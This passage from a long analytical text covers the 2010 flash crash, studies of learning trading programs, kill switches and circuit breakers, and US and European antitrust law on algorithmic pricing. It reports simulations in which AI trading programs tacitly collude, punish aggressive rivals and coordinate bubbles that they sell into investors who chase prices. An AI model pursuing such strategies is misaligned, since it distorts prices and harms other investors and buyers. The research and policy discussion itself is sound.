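At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, paused trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains how it works. Many investors leave stop orders, which turn into sales automatically once the price falls to a certain level, so one sale can set off the next. If the exchange's system finds that such a cascade would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, it stops matching buyers with sellers, though traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then sets a new starting price, just as at the start of the day.

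The fund's program kept selling after the pause, until about 2:51, while prices rose rapidly. It had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, or some 6,700 a minute. The program was therefore selling more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, but more buyers were now available. During the five-second pause, fast traders could not pass contracts to one another, and investors who thought the price too low could place orders without watching it drop further. The auction then brought the waiting orders together at a single price.

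The recovery in futures did not protect individual stocks. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after large price moves so that staff could check whether the prices were real. Each pause was prudent, but many came at once. Some firms returned with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant number withdrew completely. Sell orders then traded against placeholder quotes, which market makers post at absurd prices only because they must always quote something. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 by 2:50.

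### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' account rests mainly on the size and speed of one order. By their figures, among investors who meant to hold a position between 2:32 and 2:45, net sellers sold more than 80,000 contracts and net buyers bought about 50,000. Without the fund's 35,000, sales would have been about 45,000, slightly less than purchases. The order was therefore large enough to push sales above purchases, but this is only a rough check, since some buyers probably came only because the price had fallen.

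CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, disagreed, saying that the orders were legitimate hedging and made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent while the program was running. Both percentages are correct, but they are a weak defense, because reselling raises volume without adding buyers who will keep the contracts. The program's 75,000 contracts were about 70 times the roughly 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders left when the price hit bottom.

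Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade, including the accounts involved, to examine whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually during the crash. They identified 16 such accounts from trading on the previous three days. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days. Their second-by-second buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as before it. Slower market makers did change their behavior, although they kept the contracts they had bought until after the pause. The crash therefore didn't require a malfunction. The fast traders held few contracts and sold them on, as they usually did, but they faced an order nearly twenty times as large as the most they would hold. The study measures how trading and prices moved together, but it doesn't establish whether one caused the other. It also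 isn't independent support for the regulators' report, which relied partly on an early version of the study.

Others have looked for the cause outside the futures market. Arbitrageurs normally link the futures and share markets by buying futures when they are cheap relative to the underlying shares and selling the shares at the same time. Menkveld (2017) argues that when this link weakens, a large seller of futures can sell only to buyers in the futures market. On this view, the same order might have done little harm on a day when arbitrage was working normally.

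In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. According to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*, the CFTC alleged that Sarao had placed large sell orders he did not intend to fulfill, and that this had "directly contributed" to the crash. Aldrich and colleagues doubt that it did. They examined every change in the available buy and sell orders and found that imbalances far from the current price, where Sarao's orders stood, had little or no relation to later price changes. They think the fund's order and the day's unsettled conditions are enough to explain the crash. They argue that even if it would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

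They also found that a public record of trades in the main S&P 500 fund, known as SPY, had fallen behind as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late trades were marked as late, and prices recovered immediately afterward. This happened shortly after the futures pause, so the labels may explain part of the recovery usually attributed to the pause. They call this evidence preliminary, and the pause may have been needed for the data to catch up.

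Large orders had caused trouble even without programs to execute them. Kyle and Obizhaeva list earlier market falls that coincided with very large sales, including one in January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale was quietly selling billions of euros in futures that a rogue trader had bought. In the fund's case, automation compressed the sale into minutes and made the selling rate depend on other programs' trading. The fund's staff set that rule and could have added a minimum price, but nothing suggests they foresaw what their order would do in that market.

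### Learning to trade less

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied trading programs that learn by trial and error instead. Their simulated traders know what an asset is worth, while the rest of the market does not. These traders profit by buying below the true value, but each purchase pushes the price toward that value and leaves less profit for all of them.

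Suppose an asset usually sells for $100, but two traders know it is worth $112. Every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1. In the table, both traders pay the final price.

| Trader 1 buys | Trader 2 buys | Price | Trader 1's profit | Trader 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 4,000 | $108.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | $106.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4,500 | 3,000 | $107.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

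The first row is the competitive result, in which neither trader gains by changing its order. In the second, both hold back and earn the most they can jointly. The third shows what one trader gains by buying more while the other holds back. The structure is the same as in the two-firm pricing market, but the harm is inaccurate prices, which aren't necessarily high. The market price ends $4 below the true value when the traders compete and $6 below when they both hold back. After bad news, the traders would sell too little, and the price would stay too high.

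In the simulations, two Q-learning programs chose among 15 order sizes. A market maker set the price after seeing total orders, which included random orders from "noise traders" who knew nothing about the asset's value. "Information-insensitive investors" bought whenever the price was below its usual level and sold whenever it was above, regardless of the news. The programs earned more than competitive profits at every noise level tested, in two different ways.

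With little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading, much as Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs appeared to. Each program stored the last period's price and true value. If the price had moved much further than restrained trading would explain, both traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profit. In the example, restraint should lead to a price of $106. If noise traders usually move the price by only 10 cents, a price of $107.50 is a clear sign that someone bought too much. But if they usually move it by $10, noise could easily explain that price, so punishment cannot work.

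Dou and colleagues prove that when there are few information-insensitive investors, punishment cannot sustain high profits at any level of noise. With few such investors, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's true value from the orders it receives. Informed traders must then trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, even when they compete. Their caution makes prices too uninformative to reveal who has stopped colluding.

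Where punishment fails, a learning error shared by the programs keeps their orders small instead. Suppose noise traders are equally likely to buy or sell 10,000 shares, so the price ends $10 higher or lower than in the table. A trader who buys 4,500 shares while the other buys 3,000 then either earns $65,250 or loses $24,750. If it buys 3,000, it either earns $48,000 or loses $12,000. The larger order earns more on average, $20,250 compared with $18,000, but its possible loss is about twice as large. After that loss, a program may never try large orders again, like the pricing programs that explored too little. After a lucky gain, it repeats the order, and later results correct its estimate. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the programs drift toward small orders as if they disliked risk.

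Profits are high when there is very little or very much noise and lower in between, because more noise weakens punishment but strengthens the learning error. How much the programs value future profit affects punishment but has little effect on the learning error. Under either mechanism, prices reflect less of what the informed traders know, and the market absorbs orders less easily. In theory, having more informed traders weakens collusion and makes prices more accurate.

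Each simulation of this simple market ended only when neither program had changed its preferred orders for a million periods, which took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second, the shortest would last almost eight months and the longest nearly 1,600 years. Fast markets allow many more trades than that, but in the simulations the stock's true value became known after each trade, and in real markets it doesn't. Firms could train programs in simulations first, but what the programs learned would then depend on how well the simulation matched the market. Every program also used the same method and settings. The test of whether punishment worked covered only small departures from the learned strategy, so a longer and better-planned departure might still be profitable, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found with pricing programs.

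A firm could avoid the learning error by using a program that forgets past results more slowly. Dou and colleagues point out that its rivals would then have reason to upgrade too, until no firm earned much. When the researchers let the programs choose how quickly to forget, the programs could settle on less advanced versions, even though any one of them would have gained by switching alone to a more advanced version.

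In the Bloomberg column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the finance writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the Wharton paper's use of the word "collusion". Brown counts 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages, although the paper's abstract denies any "agreement, communication, or intent". Brown asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements.

Brown has a good point about the learning error. A human trader who avoids large positions after a painful loss does much the same thing, and few people would call that collusion. Punishment is closer to what economists call tacit collusion, which doesn't require an agreement. But the column's title goes too far if it means the results are simply competition. Dou and colleagues calculated what competing traders would earn in the same market, and the programs earned more. Prices are less accurate whether the behavior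 is called collusion or competition.

### Programs that plan a bubble

Q-learning programs react to the most recent price. Newer programs that plan several moves ahead could do more damage. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarizes a study of planning programs in a market with investors who chase price rises. The programs learned to buy together until these investors also bought, and then to sell together to those investors.

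Suppose two programs each buy 1,000 shares of something worth $100, and every 1,000 shares again move the price by $1. The programs pay $102 a share. Investors who follow the rise buy another 3,000 shares, which takes the price to $105. If both programs now sell, the price falls to $103 and each makes $1,000. Without the followers, they would have sold at $100 and lost $2,000 each. The programs profit only if the followers buy more than 1,000 shares for every dollar of the initial rise.

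Two problems make this harder to coordinate than restrained trading. Once the price has reached $105, each program earns more by selling first, at $104, than by selling second, at $103. And if one program breaks from the plan early, no large bubble forms and the others have little to punish it with. In the simulations, the programs still got around both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate form of the price rule described above. When many investors chased prices, the programs converged on strategies that created bubbles and made the market more fragile. They could also do the reverse, pushing an asset's price too low and then buying the asset back.

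Goldstein (2026), a coauthor, says such an episode ends in a crash-like reversal that makes prices more volatile. An investor who chased the price would see only an ordinary boom and bust, and so might the programs' owners if they had asked only for long-run profit. But Goldstein also says that humans may still have an advantage over AI traders in many cases, and that researchers still need to study how the two trade against each other. In the experiments, only programs played the informed traders, so the results may not carry over to markets where experienced people can spot the pattern and bet against it.

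### When many agents sell at once

Trading programs can cause a crash together without any plan to do so. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, raised this concern in a June 2026 speech to central bankers in Sintra, Portugal. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), she described the danger as AI agents all responding to the same signal in the same way at the same moment, not as agents acting irrationally.

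Agents built on the same model can make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 agents estimate a share's value, and each is typically off by $10. If their errors are unrelated, the average estimate is off by only about 32 cents, because most errors cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is off by about $5, and adding another million agents would hardly reduce that error.

If investors used models from different developers, a false news report that only one model treated as true would lead only that model's users to sell. But using different models would do little about selling that a falling price sets off directly. Suppose the 1,000 agents all hold the same index fund, each has orders to sell once the price is 5 percent below its peak, and their combined sales would lower the price by another 4 percentage points. A 6 percent fall would then become a 10 percent fall, however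 different the models are, because the same price triggers every agent's order.

Changing the selling rules works better in this case. If the agents' thresholds are spread evenly between 5 and 15 percent, only a tenth of them sell after a fall of 6 percent. Their sales lower the price by another 0.4 points. A few more agents then sell, and the fall stops at about 6.7 percent, after a sixth of them have sold. Smaller automatic sales would also help, because they would lower the price less and so set off fewer further sales. Spreading the thresholds would not be enough, though, if selling by all the agents would lower the price by 12 points instead of 4. Each round of sales would then set off a larger one until everybody had sold.

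Selling more slowly also helps if buyers need time to arrive, as they did in 2010. It helps less if the agents still sell the same total amount and nobody wants to buy at the old price.

Each investor has a reason to undo this protection. The agent with the lowest threshold sells at the best price, so an investor who cares only about its own losses will want its agent to sell first. If every investor lowers its agent's threshold for this reason, the thresholds bunch together again. An exchange, a regulator or a supplier of agents could keep them apart, since each can set rules for many investors, but a single investor cannot. An investor who knows only its own threshold also cannot predict how large a fall will be.

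The Bank of England is trying to learn how likely such selling is. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported in April that the Bank was running simulations and scenarios focused on herding, in which many investors follow one another into the same trades. Breeden disclosed the work in a letter to a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach.

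By June the Bank was going further. In the Sintra speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that central banks had to ensure "the next technology surprise does not become a test of financial stability". The Reuters journalist Phoebe Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, noted a possible change of policy, since the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough. Breeden now said that those rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that relying on a person to check everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic.

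### Trading halts, kill switches and people

The flash crash supports Breeden's doubt about human checks. The last and steepest part of the fall took 15 seconds, too little time for a person to notice it, find the cause and decide what to do. An exchange can act faster by programming a halt in advance, which doesn't require knowing who is selling or why.

However, a halt needs the right trigger. The existing market-wide circuit breakers did not go off on May 6, although the main indexes fell by 9 to 10 percent at their lowest. Afterward, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a trial rule that stopped trading in an individual stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 percent within the previous five. The rule would have halted trading in Accenture at about $36. But when no ordinary buy orders are left, the price can drop from $39 to a cent in a single trade, and a halt triggered by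 trades starts only after that trade has happened. The regulators therefore also considered forbidding trades outside a set price range, which would prevent that trade.

A halt in one market can also affect trading in another. On August 24, 2015, the E-mini fell to its 5 percent limit, and the exchange paused it from 9:25 until the stock market opened at 9:30. SPY opened 5.2 percent below the previous close, according to an SEC paper reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The pause could not make investors willing to pay the earlier price, and for the last five minutes before the opening, it left stock traders without a live price from the market they watch most closely. A halt works best when there are buyers who need a moment to arrive, which seems to have been true of E-mini futures in 2010.

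A kill switch stops one firm's program instead of the whole market. If the fund had turned its program off at 2:45, it would have kept 40,000 contracts off the market, but the worst of the fall was already over, and the fund would have had about half of the protection it wanted. Switching off a program stops its future orders but leaves the firm with the positions it has already taken, and someone still has to decide what to do with them.

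Firms can make a crash worse if many of them use their kill switches at once. The automatic pauses that took traders out of the stock market on May 6 were effectively kill switches, and many of the programs they stopped would otherwise have been buying. A supplier whose model runs thousands of investment agents would face this problem even if it acted alone, because shutting the model down would stop the agents from buying as well as selling. A switch that blocked only sales beyond a certain amount would be safer than one that blocked all trades.

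Financial markets can also cancel some trades afterward, a remedy shoppers and tenants seldom have. On the evening of May 6, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator, FINRA, canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. An investor who had sold at a 59 percent loss had no trade canceled. Uncertainty about the cutoff also gave firms another reason to stop buying, since some feared that only half of a paired trade would be canceled. The SEC later approved clearer rules.

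These tools would do little about programs that have learned to trade less. Trading less causes no sudden fall in price that would trigger a halt. Turning off one of the two traders in the earlier example would not make the price more accurate, because the remaining trader would buy 6,000 shares and the price would still stop at $106. An owner or regulator would have to compare the program's orders with those of a competitive trader, which requires knowing what the asset was worth.

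*Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve's annual symposium at Jackson Hole, proposes the more drastic safeguard of dividing markets into segments so that a human fallback survives. It argues that AI agents may come to understand how people think while people cannot reliably predict the agents. The events of May 6 give some idea of how much capacity such a fallback would need. Volume had risen nearly tenfold, and traders at the firms that switched to manual trading could keep up with only some of the stocks they usually handled.

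## What the law can reach when nobody agreed on a price

On the evening of the flash crash, the stock exchanges canceled thousands of trades without having to show that anyone had done anything wrong. Hotel guests and tenants who want their money back face a harder task, because American antitrust law lets sellers charge high and even identical prices unless competitors agreed on them.

### Why parallel prices are legal

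Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Since every contract restrains somebody, the Supreme Court decided early on that the section covers only unreasonable restraints. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about hotel-pricing software, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explained that plaintiffs must prove both that an agreement existed and that it was unreasonable. The agreement may be unspoken but must amount to a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Courts usually weigh an agreement's harms against its benefits, but price-fixing among competitors is illegal *per se*, so defendants cannot justify it by defending the resulting price.

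Similar prices do not prove an agreement, because firms can arrive at them separately. If wholesale fuel costs rise, two stations on the same road will both charge more. Tacit collusion is legal because each seller can decide alone not to cut its price.

Plaintiffs who have no direct evidence must therefore also show what lawyers call plus factors. These include a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances. The Third Circuit warns that in a market with few sellers, a motive and a refusal to cut prices may show only that the firms were watching one another.

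### Turner and Posner

Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, defended this rule in a 1962 article. One of three steelmakers has to consider how the other two will react to its prices, unlike a wheat farmer, whose output is too small to affect the market price. Turner argued that a steelmaker that allows for rivals' reactions is behaving as any sensible seller would. A judge could not usefully order it to ignore its rivals, and an order to charge the competitive price would turn the court into a price regulator. Turner preferred to change the structure of such industries, if necessary by breaking up the largest firms.

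Richard Posner, then a law professor at Stanford, replied in 1969 that high prices are not inevitable in a market with few sellers. Each seller has to choose to keep its price high and trust the others to do the same. A seller that raises its price is in effect making an offer, which its rivals accept by following. Posner thought courts could treat this as an agreement and punish it like any other cartel, which would give sellers a reason to stop without requiring judges to set prices.

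Turner's view prevailed, and even Posner eventually accepted it. As an appeals judge in a 2015 case about the price of text messages, he wrote that tacit collusion without an agreement is legal. He asked how a seller in a concentrated market would otherwise know what price it could safely charge.

Software weakens Turner's objection. Nobody can remove rivals' prices from a manager's mind, but a court could order a firm to remove them from its program's inputs, and an inspector could check. However, the order might raise prices, as leaving out rivals' prices did in Baek and colleagues' model.

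Posner's original argument is also harder to apply to software. A manager who follows a rival's price increase understands that the increase is an offer, whereas a Q-learning program only updates numbers in a table. The program's owner may not know that the price is unusually high. The threat of punishment could still work by giving the owner a reason to find out.

### Two lawsuits over the same hotel software

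Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City have sued over pricing software from Cendyn, with opposite results so far. Both groups alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub and its contracts with the hotels are the spokes. Because firms routinely buy software from vendors, plaintiffs must also show an agreement among the hotels, called the rim.

In Las Vegas, a federal court dismissed the hub-and-spoke claim and then a claim that the hotels' separate licenses with Cendyn had unreasonably restrained trade, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025). On appeal, the guests abandoned the hub-and-spoke claim, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*, and argued only about the combined effect of the licenses. They lost on August 15, 2025, when Judge Bea's opinion in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* held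 that hotels do not violate Section 1 by independently buying licenses for software that recommends prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026.

A New Jersey court dismissed the Atlantic City case on similar grounds, but the Third Circuit reinstated it on July 29, 2026. The ruling was the first by a federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing proceed, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). The guests allege that the hotels continuously sent Cendyn their private room rates and occupancy, that the program used all the hotels' data to recommend a rate to each, and that the hotels accepted 90 percent of the recommendations. Staff could override a rate only with special permission, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often its staff did so. A Cendyn executive had publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

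The judges gave particular weight to the fact that casino-hotels have more reason than most hotels to cut rates when rooms are empty, because cheap rooms bring in gamblers. Yet the guests allege that the hotels together rented 5 percent fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them. The Third Circuit wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for keeping rates high.

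The increase could have other explanations. Consumer prices in general rose by about 14 percent over those three years, which would account for more than half of it. The ruling's footnotes also show that gambling fell from about 72 percent of the casinos' revenue to about 55 percent between the 2017 and 2019 reports, so filling a room with gamblers may have become less valuable. The court didn't have to settle this, because when a defendant asks to have a case dismissed, the judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and decide only whether an illegal agreement is plausible. The guests will need much stronger evidence at the next stage.

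The New Jersey judge and the appeals court disagreed mainly about whether the guests had alleged that Cendyn pooled the hotels' private data. The trial judge found no such allegation, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain. The appeals judges found one in the statement that the program processed each hotel's data "along with" its competitors'. They added that guests could hardly describe how secret software worked before they had a right to inspect it.

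Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two appeals courts, which the Supreme Court might resolve. The conflict is smaller than the results suggest, because the Las Vegas guests had dropped their claim of an agreement among hotels by the time they reached the Ninth Circuit. That court therefore never ruled on the question that decided the Atlantic City appeal.

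### Pooled data, shared software and separate learners

These rulings give the clearest guidance on competitors that pool private data through one vendor. The Third Circuit borrows a comparison from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission. If "a guy named Bob" may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and tell them all what to charge, a program probably may not either. Pooling is not automatically illegal, but it can be evidence that the firms agreed, particularly if each knew the others were contributing data and following the recommendations.

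The hotels' right to refuse a recommendation did not defeat the claim at this stage, because an agreement on prices is illegal even if the parties sometimes depart from it. But the judges said that a claim might well fail if the firms routinely departed from the recommended prices. That could help RealPage, whose clients set rents within 1 percent of its recommendation less than half the time. Even so, a court refused to throw out the states' lawsuit against the company in the week of October 2, 2026, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026).

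Firms that separately buy the same program, and contribute no private data to it, face much less legal risk. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that sided with the hotels, asked the judges whether gas stations would break the law by using the same formulas in Excel. The judges agreed that sharing software should not be illegal in itself. If the German fuel stations' software pooled no private data, an American court would probably find its use legal, even if it raised margins.

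Section 1 is least likely to reach separate programs that learn high prices by themselves. Suppose two firms use Q-learning programs from different suppliers, and both end up charging 1.78 in Calvano and colleagues' market. The firms have no contract, shared data or private messages. Plaintiffs could argue that each firm passes up a profitable price cut, but a patient firm might do that on its own because it fears how its rival would respond. An email in which a manager chose the program because a competitor already had one would help their case, but it would show only that the manager hoped for high prices, not that the firms agreed on them. Better evidence may not exist, because the firms may never have agreed on anything.

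### What California and New York have banned

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, amends the state's antitrust law. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The data can be public or private, and the definition applies to any industry. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, which was arguably illegal already. It also forbids anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommendations, even if competitors have no agreement.

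AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit. Plaintiffs under California's antitrust law need only allege facts that make an agreement plausible, not facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. Guests with a case like the one in Las Vegas might therefore get far enough to see the defendants' internal documents, but they would still have to prove an agreement at trial.

New York's law is narrower, since it applies only to residential rentals, but it is much stricter in what it prohibits. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that gathers and analyzes several landlords' data, even if all the data are public and the landlord has never spoken to a competitor. The law also covers renewal terms and occupancy levels. It took effect in December 2025 and was the first statewide ban of its kind, according to Multifamily Dive.

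| What competitors do | Section 1 of the Sherman Act | California's AB 325 | New York's rent law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool private data through one vendor | Can help to prove an illegal agreement | Illegal with an agreement or coercion | Illegal for rents |
| Separately buy the same software, with no private data | Legal without further evidence of an agreement | Illegal with an agreement or coercion, if it uses competitors' data | Illegal for rents if it combines landlords' data |
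| Use separate programs that learn high prices | Probably legal | Outside the definition | Probably outside the ban |

RealPage sued New York's attorney general on November 26, 2025, before the ban took effect. According to Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025), RealPage argues that the ban violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by restricting lawful advice and analysis. Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) adds that RealPage accuses the state of singling out speech by its content, viewpoint and speaker. New York's lawyers replied that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge much more than a competitive market would allow.

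In 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan granted RealPage a preliminary injunction, which stops the state from enforcing the disputed part of the law while the case continues. But the judge found RealPage only "marginally" likely to succeed in showing that the law regulates protected speech, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The attorney general has asked the court to reconsider, and RealPage opposes the request.

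The dispute is over whether a recommended rent is advice or part of an act. A consultant who publishes a report on the Manhattan rental market is clearly engaging in speech. A program that enters a new rent in a landlord's system unless somebody objects is closer to setting the price. Ordinary price-fixing also uses words, but free speech has never been a defense to it, because the law punishes the agreement. New York's ban applies even without an agreement among landlords, which makes it more useful to tenants but also more vulnerable in court. California's law should be easier to defend because its bans require an agreement or coercion.

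### Europe's wider idea of coordination

The European Union forbids "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Its Court of Justice has defined these as practical cooperation that firms knowingly substitute for the risks of competition. In 2016 the court applied this idea to Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system that many travel agencies used. The system's administrator sent the agencies a message that online discounts would be limited to 3 percent, then changed the software to make larger discounts harder to offer. The court ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from the plan, for example by objecting to it or reporting it. It also ruled that sending the message was not enough to prove that an agency had read it.

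The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it. The firm is responsible if its algorithm prices illegally, just as it would be if an employee did. The guidelines also warn that competitors may exchange sensitive information illegally by feeding it into a shared pricing tool.

British law uses much the same wording. In 2016, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority fined Trod, an online poster seller, £163,371 for agreeing with a competitor not to undercut each other on Amazon. Both companies had set their repricing software to carry out the agreement.

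The European approach makes it easier to hold a vendor's clients responsible, since knowledge and silence may be enough. It does not clearly cover separate programs that learn to charge high prices, because European judges also let firms adapt intelligently to what competitors do. Treating the algorithm as an employee doesn't solve this, since two employees at rival firms who watched each other's prices without communicating would not have broken the law either.

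### Testing the prices instead of the intent

If sellers never agreed on a price, a regulator could instead examine whether each seller's prices make sense for a firm that is competing. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a statistical test for this. The test measures calibrated regret, which is much like the swap regret described earlier but allows for what the seller knew at the time. Whatever its managers intended, a seller that keeps its price high when a cut would raise its profit has much more regret than one that competes well.

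The regulator needs the seller's records of the price in each round, the resulting sales, and the odds that the program would have chosen each of the other prices. The odds matter because a program that tried low prices only on slow days would make price cuts look useless. If the program picks some prices at random, the regulator can compare prices fairly by giving more weight to the results of rarely chosen ones. The regulator usually doesn't know the seller's costs, so it calculates regret for every plausible cost and uses the lowest figure. The seller passes if that figure is below a set limit.

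Suppose a seller's program charges $10 on most days and, at random, $8 on one day in ten. Over 1,000 days its records show the following:

| Price | Days | Average daily sales | Daily profit if each unit costs $4 | Daily profit if each unit costs $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 900 | 20 | $120 | $100 |
| $8 | 100 | 35 | $140 | $105 |

If each unit costs $4, the seller would have earned $20 more a day by charging $8 on the 900 days when it charged $10. Averaged over all 1,000 days, its regret is 900 × $20 ÷ 1,000, or $18 a day. If the regulator knows only that the cost is between $3.50 and $4.50, the lowest possible regret is $11.25 a day, at a cost of $4.50. If the limit is $5 a day, the seller fails because even its lowest possible regret is above the limit.

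The test is an answer to Turner because it gives a firm a rule to follow without setting its price or forbidding it to consider rivals. It would also cover the Q-learning programs that the Sherman Act probably doesn't. A program that charges 1.78 when 1.62 would bring in about 10 percent more profit that round has high regret, and the regulator would not have to decide whether it had learned to punish or had explored too little.

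### False alarms and the burden of proof

The seller in the example tried $8 on 100 days. If daily sales at a given price typically vary by 10 units, the extra profit from charging $8 is $20 a day, give or take about $9. If the seller had tried $8 on only 10 days, the margin of error would be about $25, and charging $8 might not have increased profit. With so little data, someone has to bear the risk that the estimate is wrong.

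Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, put that risk on the seller. Their version of the test uses the highest regret compatible with the records, so missing data count against the seller. They prove that, among tests that reliably fail sellers with persistent regret, none passes more of the other sellers than theirs does. They reject best-in-hindsight regret as too weak a standard because a rival can manipulate programs that meet only that standard.

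This reverses the burden of proof. Under Section 1, the plaintiff has to prove an agreement, but here the seller has to show that its prices were competitive. A firm can collect the necessary data by adding random price changes to its program, but those changes cost money. A shopkeeper who has charged the same competitive price for years would not have that data, and so could not show that the price was competitive.

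Even a fairly accurate test for collusion would flag many innocent sellers if collusion is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 sellers are colluding, and the test flags 90 percent of them and 5 percent of the others. It would flag 18 colluding sellers and 49 innocent ones, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged sellers would be innocent. A positive result would therefore be a better reason to investigate a seller than to fine it.

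Hartline and colleagues interpret their test as suggesting a *per se* rule, under which a firm that fails the test could not defend itself by giving a good reason for its prices. That seems too strict for firms that made an honest mistake, such as the sellers in Baek and colleagues' model. Ordering those sellers to correct their demand estimates should be enough to bring their prices down.

Some firms also have good reasons to give up profit today. As Hartline explains, the standard theory of regret assumes that a price affects profit only in the round when the seller charges it. A new shop may charge very little to win regular customers, and a hotel may refuse cheap bookings to keep rooms free for a conference. Both would show regret, even though neither is colluding.

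### High prices that would pass

A seller can pass the test by overstating its costs, as Hartline and colleagues acknowledge. If the seller in the example persuades the regulator that each unit might cost $5 instead of $4, its regret falls to $4.50 a day, just under the limit. In the two-firm market, both firms could charge the monopoly price of 1.93 and show no regret if they claimed a cost of 1.53 instead of the true cost of 1. The regulator would need to check invoices and wages as well as prices, which is close to the price regulation that Turner wanted courts to avoid.

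Prices can also rise a long way before regret becomes noticeable. In the earlier example with three landlords, the two that maximized their joint profit charged $1,761, 17 percent more than the competitive rent. Either could have earned only 2 percent more by cutting its rent to about $1,541. A limit on regret low enough to catch them would also catch many landlords that had only made a slightly inaccurate forecast.

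In Brown and MacKay's example of fast pricing software, the slow seller S and the fast seller F would both pass the test with honest records, although both charge well above the competitive price. S's records would correctly show that price cuts were unprofitable, and F always charges its most profitable price given S's price.

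## Competing accounts of who is in control

If two sellers can both pass a regret test while charging well above the competitive price, neither has a mistake to correct, and it is hard to say who controls what buyers pay. Regulators, economists and AI researchers have given several answers. They disagree partly about facts, such as how much a firm would lose by changing its goal alone, and partly about what kind of control matters.

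### Prices that nobody ever chose

One answer is that firms have lost no control over market prices by using software, because nobody controlled those prices before. Hayek admired the tin market because no one directed it. Jonathan Hall, who sits on the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, describes financial markets similarly in *Monsters in the deep* (2024). In his description, each trader only wants a return, but their trades together turn scattered information into prices that roughly reflect it. This argument doesn't depend on the traders being people. Hall expects that neural networks could one day do the traders' analysis and might bring prices closer to their fair value.

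People who take this view add that each firm keeps the control it always had. It can give its software another goal, set a maximum price or switch the program off. RealPage likewise says that landlords may refuse any recommendation. Similarly, people think of a wheat farmer as controlling the farm, including how much to plant, even though the farmer has no say over the price of wheat.

The comparison with a wheat farmer is fair as far as powers go, but the farmer sells at a competitive price, and a landlord or fuel station with pricing software may not. A firm's powers can stay the same while its market becomes worse for buyers.

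### The manager's responsibility

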